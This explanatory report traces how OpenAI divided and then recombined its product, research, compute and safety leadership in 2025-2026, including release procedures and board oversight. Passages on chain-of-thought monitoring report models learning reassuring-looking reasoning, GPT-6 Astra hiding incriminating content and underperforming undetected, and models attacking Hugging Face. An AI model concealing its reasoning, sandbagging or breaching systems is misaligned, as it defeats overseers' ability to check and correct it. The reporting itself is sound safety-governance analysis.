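# OpenAI's 2025 split between Applications under Fidji Simo and research, compute and safety under Sam Altman

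## What did OpenAI divide in 2025, and who ran each part?

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put most of its product and business functions into a new division, Applications, and hired Fidji Simo to run it. Simo was then chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company. Altman remained chief executive of OpenAI, and the research, computing and safety teams continued to report directly to him.

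The arrangement lasted less than a year in that form. In March 2026, Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams, as Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. In July, Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* that Simo would not return to the job.

### Why Altman wanted a second chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits everyone. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published on 7 May, Altman argued that the lab had since taken on two more businesses. ChatGPT had made it a consumer product company with hundreds of millions of users. More recently, it had become an infrastructure company because it needed so much compute,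 meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models. People at OpenAI also use "compute" for the teams that obtain these things. Altman wrote that each of these efforts could be a large company.

The infrastructure claim was not exaggerated. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*, pointed to Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres by 2029.

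There were also more personal reasons. Altman had roughly two dozen people reporting to him and had been trying for months to hand over some of the work, according to a Wall Street Journal profile quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's Second CEO Tasked With A Lot of First CEO Stuff*. The Information, the news site that broke the story of Simo's hiring, reported that Altman had expressed a lack of interest in running the entire company. The report relied on two unnamed sources, but Altman said something similar on the record a few months later. Investors had reason to care because, as Kahn noted, several of OpenAI's largest backers had said they invested as much out of admiration for Altman as for the technology.

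Altman had already tried a smaller version of the change. On 24 March 2025, he announced in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, would take over the business and its day-to-day operations. Lightcap's new duties included international expansion and partnerships with companies such as Microsoft and Apple, while Altman focused more on research and product, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO’s role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025). Fortune (2025) remarked that Lightcap's duties looked like a chief executive's. Altman also promoted Mark Chen to chief research officer and Julia Villagra to chief people officer.

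In March, Altman handed off operations to spend more time on research and products. Six weeks later he also gave up day-to-day charge of most products, and Lightcap, who had just taken on a wider role, learned that a newcomer would rank above him in the business.

### What the May memo changed

Altman had meant to announce Simo's hiring a few weeks later, but a leak forced him to send the message early. The important parts of the short message are mostly about reporting lines, the chains of managers that run from each team up to the chief executive. Managers in a team's chain can set its priorities, and they usually also control its budget and influence its managers' careers.

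Altman wrote that Simo would join as CEO of Applications and report to him. He described Applications as a group of "existing business and operational teams" responsible for how OpenAI's research reaches the world, but did not list the teams. Kahn understood Applications to combine two existing groups, one that built and marketed products and one that supported commercial operations. Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side* (2025) described the remit as product, operations and finance.

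Altman wrote that three other organisations, Research, Compute and Safety Systems, would "continue to report directly to me", and that he would give them more of his attention. Safety Systems tests OpenAI's models for harm and builds the safeguards for their release. The reporting change affected the product and business teams, which now reported to Altman through Simo.

In March, Altman had included infrastructure among Lightcap's duties. If Compute still reported to Altman in May, then either Lightcap's share of infrastructure was the commercial side or the March assignment had not lasted, but Altman did not explain which.

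Altman handed over the management of Applications but kept the final say over it. He wrote in the same memo that he would directly oversee success across all of OpenAI's "pillars", which he named as Research, Compute and Applications, and would stay closely involved in key company decisions. Safety Systems was not one of the pillars and appears only in the list of organisations reporting to him.

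Suppose a product manager wants a new model in ChatGPT next week, and a tester in Safety Systems wants another month to examine it. Under the new structure, Simo could not overrule the tester by rank, because the tester's superiors did not report to her. The first manager the two sides shared was Altman, who was responsible for both the product's success and the model's safety. The structure could keep Applications from giving orders directly to the safety staff, but it could not stop Altman from feeling pressure himself or passing it on.

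Fortune's 2026 profile *Fidji Simo* describes Altman as "effectively splitting the company in two", while Altman wrote in a memo that "We remain one OpenAI". Fortune's description fits the reporting lines below the chief executive, but both parts still answered to Altman.

Simo's account of working with Altman supports this reading. She told Business Insider in 2026 that she had a chief executive's responsibilities so that she could run her part of the company with autonomy. She said Altman deferred to her when he did not feel strongly about something, and they argued it out when he did. Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI's 'CEO of Applications'* (2026), which quotes the interview, concluded that she did not seem to be Altman's equal. That seems right despite her title. Simo was on OpenAI's board when Altman hired her, but by November 2025 The Information listed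 eight directors, including Altman but not Simo.

### Simo's remit

Simo had spent a decade at Facebook, where she helped build the advertising business and ran the main app from 2019 to 2021. She then led Instacart through its stock market listing in 2023 and expanded its advertising revenue. This experience made her an obvious candidate for OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars, was considering going public and had not yet sold any advertising.

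Simo started on 18 August 2025. In a note published a month earlier, *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all*, Simo (2025) described the job as helping to get OpenAI's technologies into the hands of more people. According to a WIRED interview, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful* (Schiffer, 2025), she was in charge of ChatGPT and nearly every function that might earn money, and her mandate included how advertising might work in the product. She told Schiffer that Altman had wanted to be free to focus on research and compute, and that she was trying to give him the time.

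How much of the company Simo ran is less clear. In *Instacart's former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk*, published in July, Field (2025) put her share at one-third or more. A month later, in *The power shift inside OpenAI*, Heath (2025) expected her to oversee most of the roughly 3,000 employees. Fortune's 2026 profile put her share at nearly two-thirds. These estimates do not strictly conflict, since the July figure was a minimum, but OpenAI may also have been deciding over the summer which functions would move.

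At a dinner the week before, Heath asked Altman whether OpenAI might come to resemble Alphabet, Google's parent company, which uses profits from search to fund a range of experiments. Altman said OpenAI had a big consumer technology company, a vast infrastructure project, a research lab, and a collection of new things such as robots and devices. "I can't run four companies," he said, adding that it was an open question whether he could run one. Simo was to run the consumer technology company.

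### Who was expected to report to whom

*The power shift inside OpenAI*, a Verge newsletter published at the end of Simo's first week, is the fullest contemporary account of the two sides. Heath warned that the reporting lines were not final, and some changed within two weeks. The last column of the table compares his list with later reporting.

| Executive | Post in August 2025 | Expected to report to | What later reports show |
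|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | Simo | Accounts conflict |
| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer | Simo | Confirmed |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer | Simo | Moved to research in September 2025 |
| Srinivas Narayanan | Head of software engineering | Simo | Placed under Lightcap in September 2025 |
| Heads of marketing, policy, legal and HR | Various | Simo | Supported, except for policy |
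| Greg Brockman | President | Altman | Confirmed |
| Mark Chen | Chief research officer | Altman | Consistent with later accounts |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist | Altman | Consistent with later accounts |
| Peter Welinder | Vice president, consumer hardware | Altman | Expectation only |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety | Altman | Supported |

Friar's reporting line is the clearest on Simo's side. Nusca (2026), in *Things are getting weird on OpenAI’s leadership team*, drawing on The Information, reported that Friar had reported to Simo since August 2025. Nusca thought this odd, since a chief financial officer normally reports to the chief executive. The arrangement shows how far Applications extended beyond apps, because the person responsible for the whole company's finances, including the money for research and data centres, belonged to the product and business half.

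Weil and Narayanan changed roles almost at once. On 2 September, as Field reported in *OpenAI starts building out its app team*, Weil moved to research to start a group on AI for science, working closely with Chen. His former product team, including Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, began reporting directly to Simo. Narayanan took charge of the technology for business customers, under Lightcap. Simo also gained a chief technology officer for Applications, Vijaye Raji, who joined through OpenAI's $1.1 billion purchase of his company, Statsig, which makes tools for testing product changes on users.

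No account settles whether Lightcap ever reported to Simo. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that he, Friar and Weil would answer to her instead of Altman, according to Futurism's *More Time to Compute*. When he left the COO role in April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that he would now lead special projects and report directly to Altman, which suggests that he had not been doing so before. But Fortune (2026) later wrote that in the new role he "still reported" to Altman, which suggests that nothing had changed. It is more likely that he did work under Simo for a time, since the leader of the team he acquired in September had "Applications" in their title.

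The best evidence for the remaining functions on Simo's side is a speaker's biography, Cannes Lions' *Fidji Simo*, which puts the marketing, legal and people teams under her, along with sales and finance. It does not mention policy. Simo had no leader for the people team, because Villagra announced in Simo's first week that she was leaving, five months after being promoted.

The Information's November 2025 chart shows Brockman reporting to Altman, and Palazzolo's July 2026 update, *OpenAI*, still shows him there. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems for two years. He fits the same pattern, because Altman gave up direct oversight of safety in March 2026 and so must have held it until then. The only evidence for Chen and Pachocki, who led research, is Schiffer's general statement that Altman managed research and compute while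 Simo managed "everything else". That phrase was too broad, since it would have put Safety Systems under Simo.

The compute side had no counterpart to Simo. Brockman oversaw projects such as Stargate, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Altman intended to eventually bring in someone of similar seniority to lead infrastructure. Until then, Altman and Brockman largely ran that part of the company.

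### Work that crossed the line

The division was less neat than the table shows. Altman kept consumer hardware, which OpenAI was developing with the designer Jony Ive, even though it is a product. Chen worked on the research side, but his job also required him to serve Applications. Altman had defined that job in March as tightly integrating research and product development so that discoveries became products faster.

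Applications also handled some safety work. Raji's responsibilities as its technology chief included a team named Integrity, according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). Technology companies generally use that name for work against fraud and abuse. Simo told Schiffer that mental health had been one of her first two initiatives, and she described efforts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in acute distress and to add parental controls. The executive whose main task was to increase ChatGPT's use and revenue therefore also oversaw, at least in part, some of the decisions about how it should treat vulnerable users.

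## What did the research leaders do, and who decided whether a model was safe to release?

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, led research at OpenAI in 2025. They had a great deal of influence over what OpenAI's models could do, but neither post included the authority to release a model. Under a separate procedure, Altman or someone he chose made the final management decision on releases.

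### Direction and management

Pachocki became chief scientist in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left. According to MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Pachocki and Chen together in July 2025, Pachocki set the research roadmap and long-term technical vision, while Chen shaped and managed the research teams. They shared responsibility for keeping OpenAI ahead of rivals such as Google, the magazine wrote.

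The long-term goal was to automate research. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, an interview with the investment firm a16z, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed building an automated researcher that could come up with new ideas. In a livestream with Altman that October, Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to have a system as useful as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

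Chen's job was closer to running a large laboratory. He started his career in finance and later led the teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex, according to Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*. By December 2025 he was helping to rank some 300 projects and decide which ideas received compute in a lab of about 500 people, according to the podcast *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). This gave him a lot of power, because researchers need chips to test ideas about large models.

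However, Chen, the head of research, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, could only divide up research's share of compute. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an October 2025 interview that Altman and Simo were among the leaders who decided how to split compute between research and products. Simo therefore had some say over how much research OpenAI could do.

Chen was also responsible for some safety work. When Altman expanded Chen's role in March 2025, he told staff in a message OpenAI published at the time that Chen would "push the frontier in capability and safety". There is a good argument for giving both to one person, because safety researchers need access to the newest models, and many of their methods only work if the people training a model use them. But safety projects then compete with capability projects for the same chips, and the same manager ranks them. This had already caused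 trouble at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team on controlling future superintelligent systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards.

### Pachocki on reading a model's reasoning

Pachocki has promoted chain-of-thought monitoring more than any other safety idea. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second AI model can check these steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Researchers call a model "monitorable" if its written reasoning reveals enough about its behaviour for this to work.

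In July 2025, Pachocki and Chen co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper, with researchers from several AI companies and institutes. The paper argued that monitoring a model's reasoning was a promising safety method but a fragile one, because changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

Pachocki explained in a post on X that month that if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reassuring reasoning while behaving as badly as before. OpenAI therefore tried to avoid training directly on the content of the reasoning. Pachocki added that this was easier if the raw reasoning stayed hidden from users, because once it became part of the product, OpenAI would have strong reasons to make it polite and presentable and would have to train on it. He said the idea had influenced the design of OpenAI's reasoning models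 since the first, o1-preview.

A safety aim from the research side shaped what Applications could offer. Some users would like to see a model's full reasoning, but showing it could make it less useful for oversight.

That April, Pachocki was still discussing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). By September, OpenAI had published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" but reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection.

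OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The two findings are compatible, but the second becomes harder to rely on if the first trend continues, because monitoring is one way to check whether a model is behaving well.

### From training to launch

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains OpenAI's written rules for release. OpenAI issued the second version on 15 April 2025, about three weeks before Altman announced Applications. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

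The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

| Who | Part in a release | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains the model | No formal veto |
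| Safety Systems and Preparedness | Test the model and prepare safeguards | No formal veto |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation | No |
| Chief executive, or a person he designates | Makes the final management decision | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety decisions for the board | Yes |
| Full board | Oversees management | Yes, by reversing a decision |

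Suppose Chen's researchers have trained a new model for ChatGPT. If it is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, the framework applies automatically. The framework covers an update to an existing model only if the update could plausibly reach a new level of dangerous capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, and this is one of the few questions on which its decision is final.

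Safety Systems and the staff who handle Preparedness, OpenAI's assessment of catastrophic risks, then test the model. (In 2026 OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team.) Testers try to find out the most that a determined attacker could get from the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a pathogen. The testers compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

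The group then judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes it considerably easier to cause severe harm in ways that are already possible, for example by helping someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways to cause severe harm, for example by helping an expert design a dangerous new pathogen.

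Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff describe the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, along with how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, request more testing or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

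OpenAI describes the group's members as safety leaders from across the company. They are well placed to understand the evidence, but they have little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair, and members serve one year at a time. Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The decision then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership can reject the group's advice, accept the remaining risk and approve the release. It can also decide without the group's participation because, in OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The definition would allow Altman to designate a product executive, including the head of Applications.

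OpenAI promises not to release a High-capability model without sufficient safeguards, but this rule is less strict than it appears because the chief executive has the final say, within management, on what counts as sufficient.

The April 2025 revision also gave OpenAI more room to release powerful models. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The revision's wording on rivals is narrower than this report suggests, because OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

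New laws added some obligations in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with rules in California and the European Union, committed the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk was above acceptable levels, and to document why it considered the risks of each covered model acceptable. But it referred readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes deployment decisions. The laws therefore seem to have changed what OpenAI must write down and publish more than who decides whether to release a model.

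On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, the first test of the rules for that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

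OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI launched the model two days later. It explained its technical reasons at length but did not name the person who approved the release or describe the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) had noted in August that OpenAI also had not said who decided to slow Astra down. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI followed some of its technical rules, but these accounts do not show whether Altman accepted or overruled the group's advice.

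### The board committee's power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee was above Altman. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, Altman left and OpenAI made the committee independent of management. The committee, together with the full board, gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members OpenAI named were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

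The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had been examining the plan because they oversee charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

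- The committee would remain part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.
- It could require additional safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, although he could attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

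The second condition matters most for release decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework alone, the committee "can review decisions" and the board may reverse them. The conditions let the committee itself stop a model, without having to show that anyone broke the framework's rules.

It is not known how much the committee uses this power. Kolter said in a November 2025 interview that it could ask for delays until OpenAI had put certain protections in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. The committee depends on management for much of its information, since company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. It can demand more, but its members have to know what to ask for.

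OpenAI has held models back. In September 2026, for example, it delayed one over security concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The delay shows that someone at OpenAI was willing to postpone a release, but it is not evidence that the committee intervened.

### Rules, personality and wellbeing

Many decisions about ChatGPT never go through this procedure. A chatbot that flatters its users or responds badly to someone in distress can do damage without coming close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The April 2025 revision excluded another such risk by removing persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage policies, misuse investigations and Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A year later, OpenAI brought manipulation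 back into its formal risk categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but called its approach "exploratory" and expected to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

It therefore matters which side of the company handled these questions, and the answer is different for each.

Safety teams were initially responsible for OpenAI's usage policies, the rules on what people may do with its products. In a paper for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its "platform safety teams" defined the policies, monitored how people used the models and took action against violations. Later that year, Applications became responsible for the Integrity team, whose work probably overlapped with enforcing those policies.

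Research was responsible for the models' personality. A group of about 14 people called Model Behavior worked on matters such as tone, political bias and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that Chen was merging the group into the larger Post Training team, which refines models after their initial training. Chen told staff that the merger would bring the work closer to core model development. Joanne Jang, who had founded the group, left it to start a new research team that would report to Chen at first. Model Behavior therefore stayed in research rather than moving to Applications, even though a model's personality obviously affects how much people enjoy using ChatGPT.

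Both sides worked on users' wellbeing. Simo oversaw product features such as parental controls, while a safety research team called Model Policy worked on how the models should respond to people in distress. In November 2025, WIRED reported that the team's leader, Andrea Vallone, was leaving and that the team would report to Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, in the meantime. A single change to how ChatGPT handled a conversation about suicide could therefore involve staff under Heidecke, Chen and Simo. The Preparedness Framework did not require anyone to consult the Safety Advisory Group unless the change also raised a risk of severe harm.

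### Managing safety staff and deciding on releases

OpenAI could change who managed, paid and promoted its safety testers without changing who could block a release if their tests went badly. When Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety teams in March 2026, their staff got a new boss, but under the Preparedness Framework the final management decision on a release still belonged to Altman or his designee.

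## How did the division change in 2026?

OpenAI undid most of the 2025 division in less than four months. In March 2026, Altman put the safety teams under the head of research. In April, Simo went on leave and Brockman, who already ran compute, took over products as well. By mid-July, Simo had stepped down and OpenAI reportedly had no plans to replace her. By then, there were also two more managers between Altman and the head of safety than a year earlier.

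### March: safety and security get new managers

On 24 March, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". In May 2025, he had promised to give more of his attention to safety, as well as to research and compute.

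Safety moved into the research organisation under Chen, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, while security moved to Brockman's "scaling" organisation. Both details are second-hand, but Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* credits them to The Information, which first reported the story.

There is some logic to separating security from safety, because security staff protect models and computer systems from theft and attack, and much of that work takes place in the infrastructure that Brockman ran. But the two jobs overlap when a model tries to break into other systems, and after March nobody below Altman was responsible for both. Altman had just said he wanted to spend his time on other things.

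OpenAI also renamed Applications "AGI Deployment" and changed Simo's title to match. The AI Daily Brief judged that Simo was now effectively in charge, since Altman was stepping back from day-to-day commercial strategy. She held that position for ten days.

In the same message, Altman said OpenAI would close its video app, Sora, which employees had complained was a drag on computing resources. Disney then abandoned a planned $1 billion investment tied to Sora. OpenAI was so short of compute that it gave up a well-known consumer product, which helps explain why control of compute mattered so much in the following months.

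### April to August: Brockman takes over products

Simo told staff on 3 April that she was taking several weeks of medical leave. Her memo, which Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* describes, shared out the work of her division:

- Brockman took over the product organisation.
- Friar, the chief financial officer, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, split the oversight of business and operations.
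- Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, also took on most of Lightcap's duties when he left the operating post for special projects.
- Kwon's strategy organisation gained OpenAI's work with governments.

Applications had been a single organisation under one leader. Four people now ran different parts of it, and one of them also ran compute. The change was supposed to be temporary, but the division was already losing other leaders. The Next Web noted that OpenAI lost three senior people on a single day that month: Weil, who had moved from products to research the previous September; Narayanan, who ran the technology for business customers; and Bill Peebles, the head of Sora.

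In May, OpenAI made Brockman's product role official and combined ChatGPT with Codex, its programming product. In the longer term, it planned to bring several of its products together in a "super app".

Simo announced on 9 July that she would become a part-time adviser because of her health. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* (Ray, 2026), she wrote that her recovery would be longer and more complex than she had expected. The next day, CNBC reported that OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement and described Brockman as the "new second-in-command", according to *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026). Bloomberg had seen a memo in which Simo divided her responsibilities among Brockman, Friar and Kwon. Brockman's share included go-to-market strategy, or how OpenAI sells its products.

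Two more business leaders left in August. Lightcap announced that he was leaving OpenAI altogether, and Dresser left after eight months as chief revenue officer. OpenAI replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, who had been president of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that Brockman, rather than Altman, supplied the quotation for the announcement. That suggests, but does not prove, that the sales organisation now answers to Brockman.

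Observers disagree about how deliberate the changes were. Hayden Field, a Verge reporter interviewed in the site's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, did not think Brockman had a master plan. In Field's account, executives left or changed jobs, Brockman filled the gaps, and Altman was comfortable with this because Brockman had resigned in protest when the board briefly fired Altman in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes the changes mainly to strategy, and one of its unnamed sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Both explanations could be partly right, since Simo's leave was not part of any strategy but the decision not to replace her was deliberate.

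### July: another manager between safety and Altman

In the week of Simo's announcement, Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that he was leaving too. WIRED's Maxwell Zeff reported that Heidecke's departure followed a reorganisation meant to integrate safety with research. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese.

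The July change put Glaese in charge of both alignment research and Safety Systems. Chen said the aim was to involve safety staff earlier in developing new models. Press reports described the change as OpenAI folding safety into research, but if the accounts from March are right, safety had already been in Chen's organisation for more than three months.

Several other people who had worked on safety or ethics left around the same time. Joshua Achiam had led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI disbanded it in February and made him "chief futurist". He announced his departure the same week as Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August.

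Counting managers is the easiest way to see the effect on the reporting line. Suppose the head of safety wants Altman to approve more staff for testing and has to send the request up the normal chain.

| Date | Reporting line | Managers in between |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Heidecke → Altman | None |
| April 2026 | Heidecke → Chen (partly inferred) → Altman (inferred) | One: Chen |
| August 2026 | Jain → Glaese → Chen (inferred) → Altman (inferred) | Two: Glaese and Chen |

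The first row follows *The power shift inside OpenAI*. Chen's place in the second row is only partly inferred, because the reports from March put safety in his organisation but do not establish that Heidecke answered directly to him. If another manager was between them, the count for April would be higher.

Zeff's report supports the reporting line between Jain and Glaese. The line between Glaese and Chen has weaker support, since only a little-known newsletter, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, states it outright. It is still very likely correct, because Chen announced Glaese's new role and she was a vice president in the organisation he ran. Chen's own line to Altman is inferred from the 2025 accounts.

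In August 2025, the heads of products and safety both reported directly to Altman. A year later, only the head of products did. If Jain and Brockman disagreed, Altman would still be the first manager they had in common, but Jain's objection would normally pass through Glaese and Chen before it reached him. Either could settle the objection or drop it. Altman might also find it harder to dismiss if Chen, his chief research officer, supported it.

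### August: did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining. According to the newspaper, the company had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

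The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February. He stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Nobody appears to have been laid off.

OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for all three kinds of capability the Preparedness Framework tracks, and that they all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published the denial.

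Despite the denial, both sides agree that different people are responsible for different risks, and TNW wrote that this was not in dispute. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team.

Scandinaro was in charge of Preparedness as a whole until the summer, and the spokesperson's statement did not name a successor. The lack of a named head below Jain favours the Financial Times's account. But if all of the subject leaders report to Jain, TNW's original article went too far in concluding that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain would have it, while also being responsible for the rest of Safety Systems.

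The change also put more managers between some specialists and Altman. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the person in charge of biological risks reports to him through Jain, Glaese and Chen.

### Products and compute under one executive

In 2025, Simo ran products and Brockman oversaw compute infrastructure, so a dispute between them went to Altman. By August 2026, Brockman was in charge of both.

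Brockman's responsibilities had become very broad. Field listed the scaling organisation, the core product and platform, core infrastructure, data science, growth, advertising and everything for consumers, from ChatGPT to health and personal finance. Brockman was also in charge of the products for businesses. Field said he controlled all four arms of the company, but research was not on the list, and Chen's July memo shows that Chen was still managing it. Brockman told reporters that month that he had been "very focused" on compute and "model execution" the year before, and was now focused on the "compute-powered economy".

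If ChatGPT had needed more chips in 2025 to keep up with demand, and Chen's researchers had needed the same chips to train a model, Simo would have argued for ChatGPT and Chen for research. Brockman, who was responsible for the supply of chips, managed neither group. In 2026, the executive responsible for the supply also has to answer for ChatGPT's growth, so Chen no longer has a colleague in charge of compute who has no product targets. He can still appeal to Altman.

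It is unclear whether Brockman can make this decision alone. In 2025 Altman and Simo both helped divide compute between research and products, and OpenAI has not said who took Simo's place in those discussions. Field expected Brockman to face hard choices over compute, because researchers sometimes complain that they get too little while the product side wants all of it. Field did not describe a formal change in who allocates compute.

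As Brockman took on products, he moved further from the daily work of building data centres. Chris Malone, who ran that work, began reporting to a vice president, Sachin Katti, instead of Brockman, and then left in late August. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that OpenAI split his responsibilities between three people and appointed an unnamed chief technology officer for computing capacity. Altman had said in March that he would focus on data centres, but his part seems to be mainly financing and supply chains, while Brockman's organisation does the building.

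### Who answers to whom in December 2026

The most detailed reports on the current structure date from July to September 2026, so the last column of this table could be out of date if OpenAI has since made changes that no one has reported.

| Function | August 2025 | December 2026, on the latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Simo, under Altman | Brockman, under Altman |
| Sales | Part of Simo's division | Rajic, probably under Brockman |
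| Finance | Friar, under Simo | Friar; reporting line unclear |
| Compute | Brockman, under Altman | Brockman, with Katti over data centres |
| Research | Chen and Pachocki, under Altman | Chen and Pachocki, probably still under Altman |
| Safety | Heidecke, under Altman | Jain, under Glaese, who is under Chen |
| Security | Under Altman's direct oversight | Probably Brockman |

It is unclear whether Jain is still the interim head of Safety Systems. In July OpenAI was looking for a permanent head, according to The Next Web. By 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim", but this may only have been a shorter title.

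Reports from March put security under Brockman, but later accounts of his growing responsibilities do not mention it. He probably still oversees security, since he kept the organisation it joined.

Research has had the most stable leadership. Pachocki still signed *An Alien Mind* (2026), his 6 September essay on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, as chief scientist. But safety staff continued to leave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had previously led transparency work on the safety team, quit in early October and called for much stronger safeguards.

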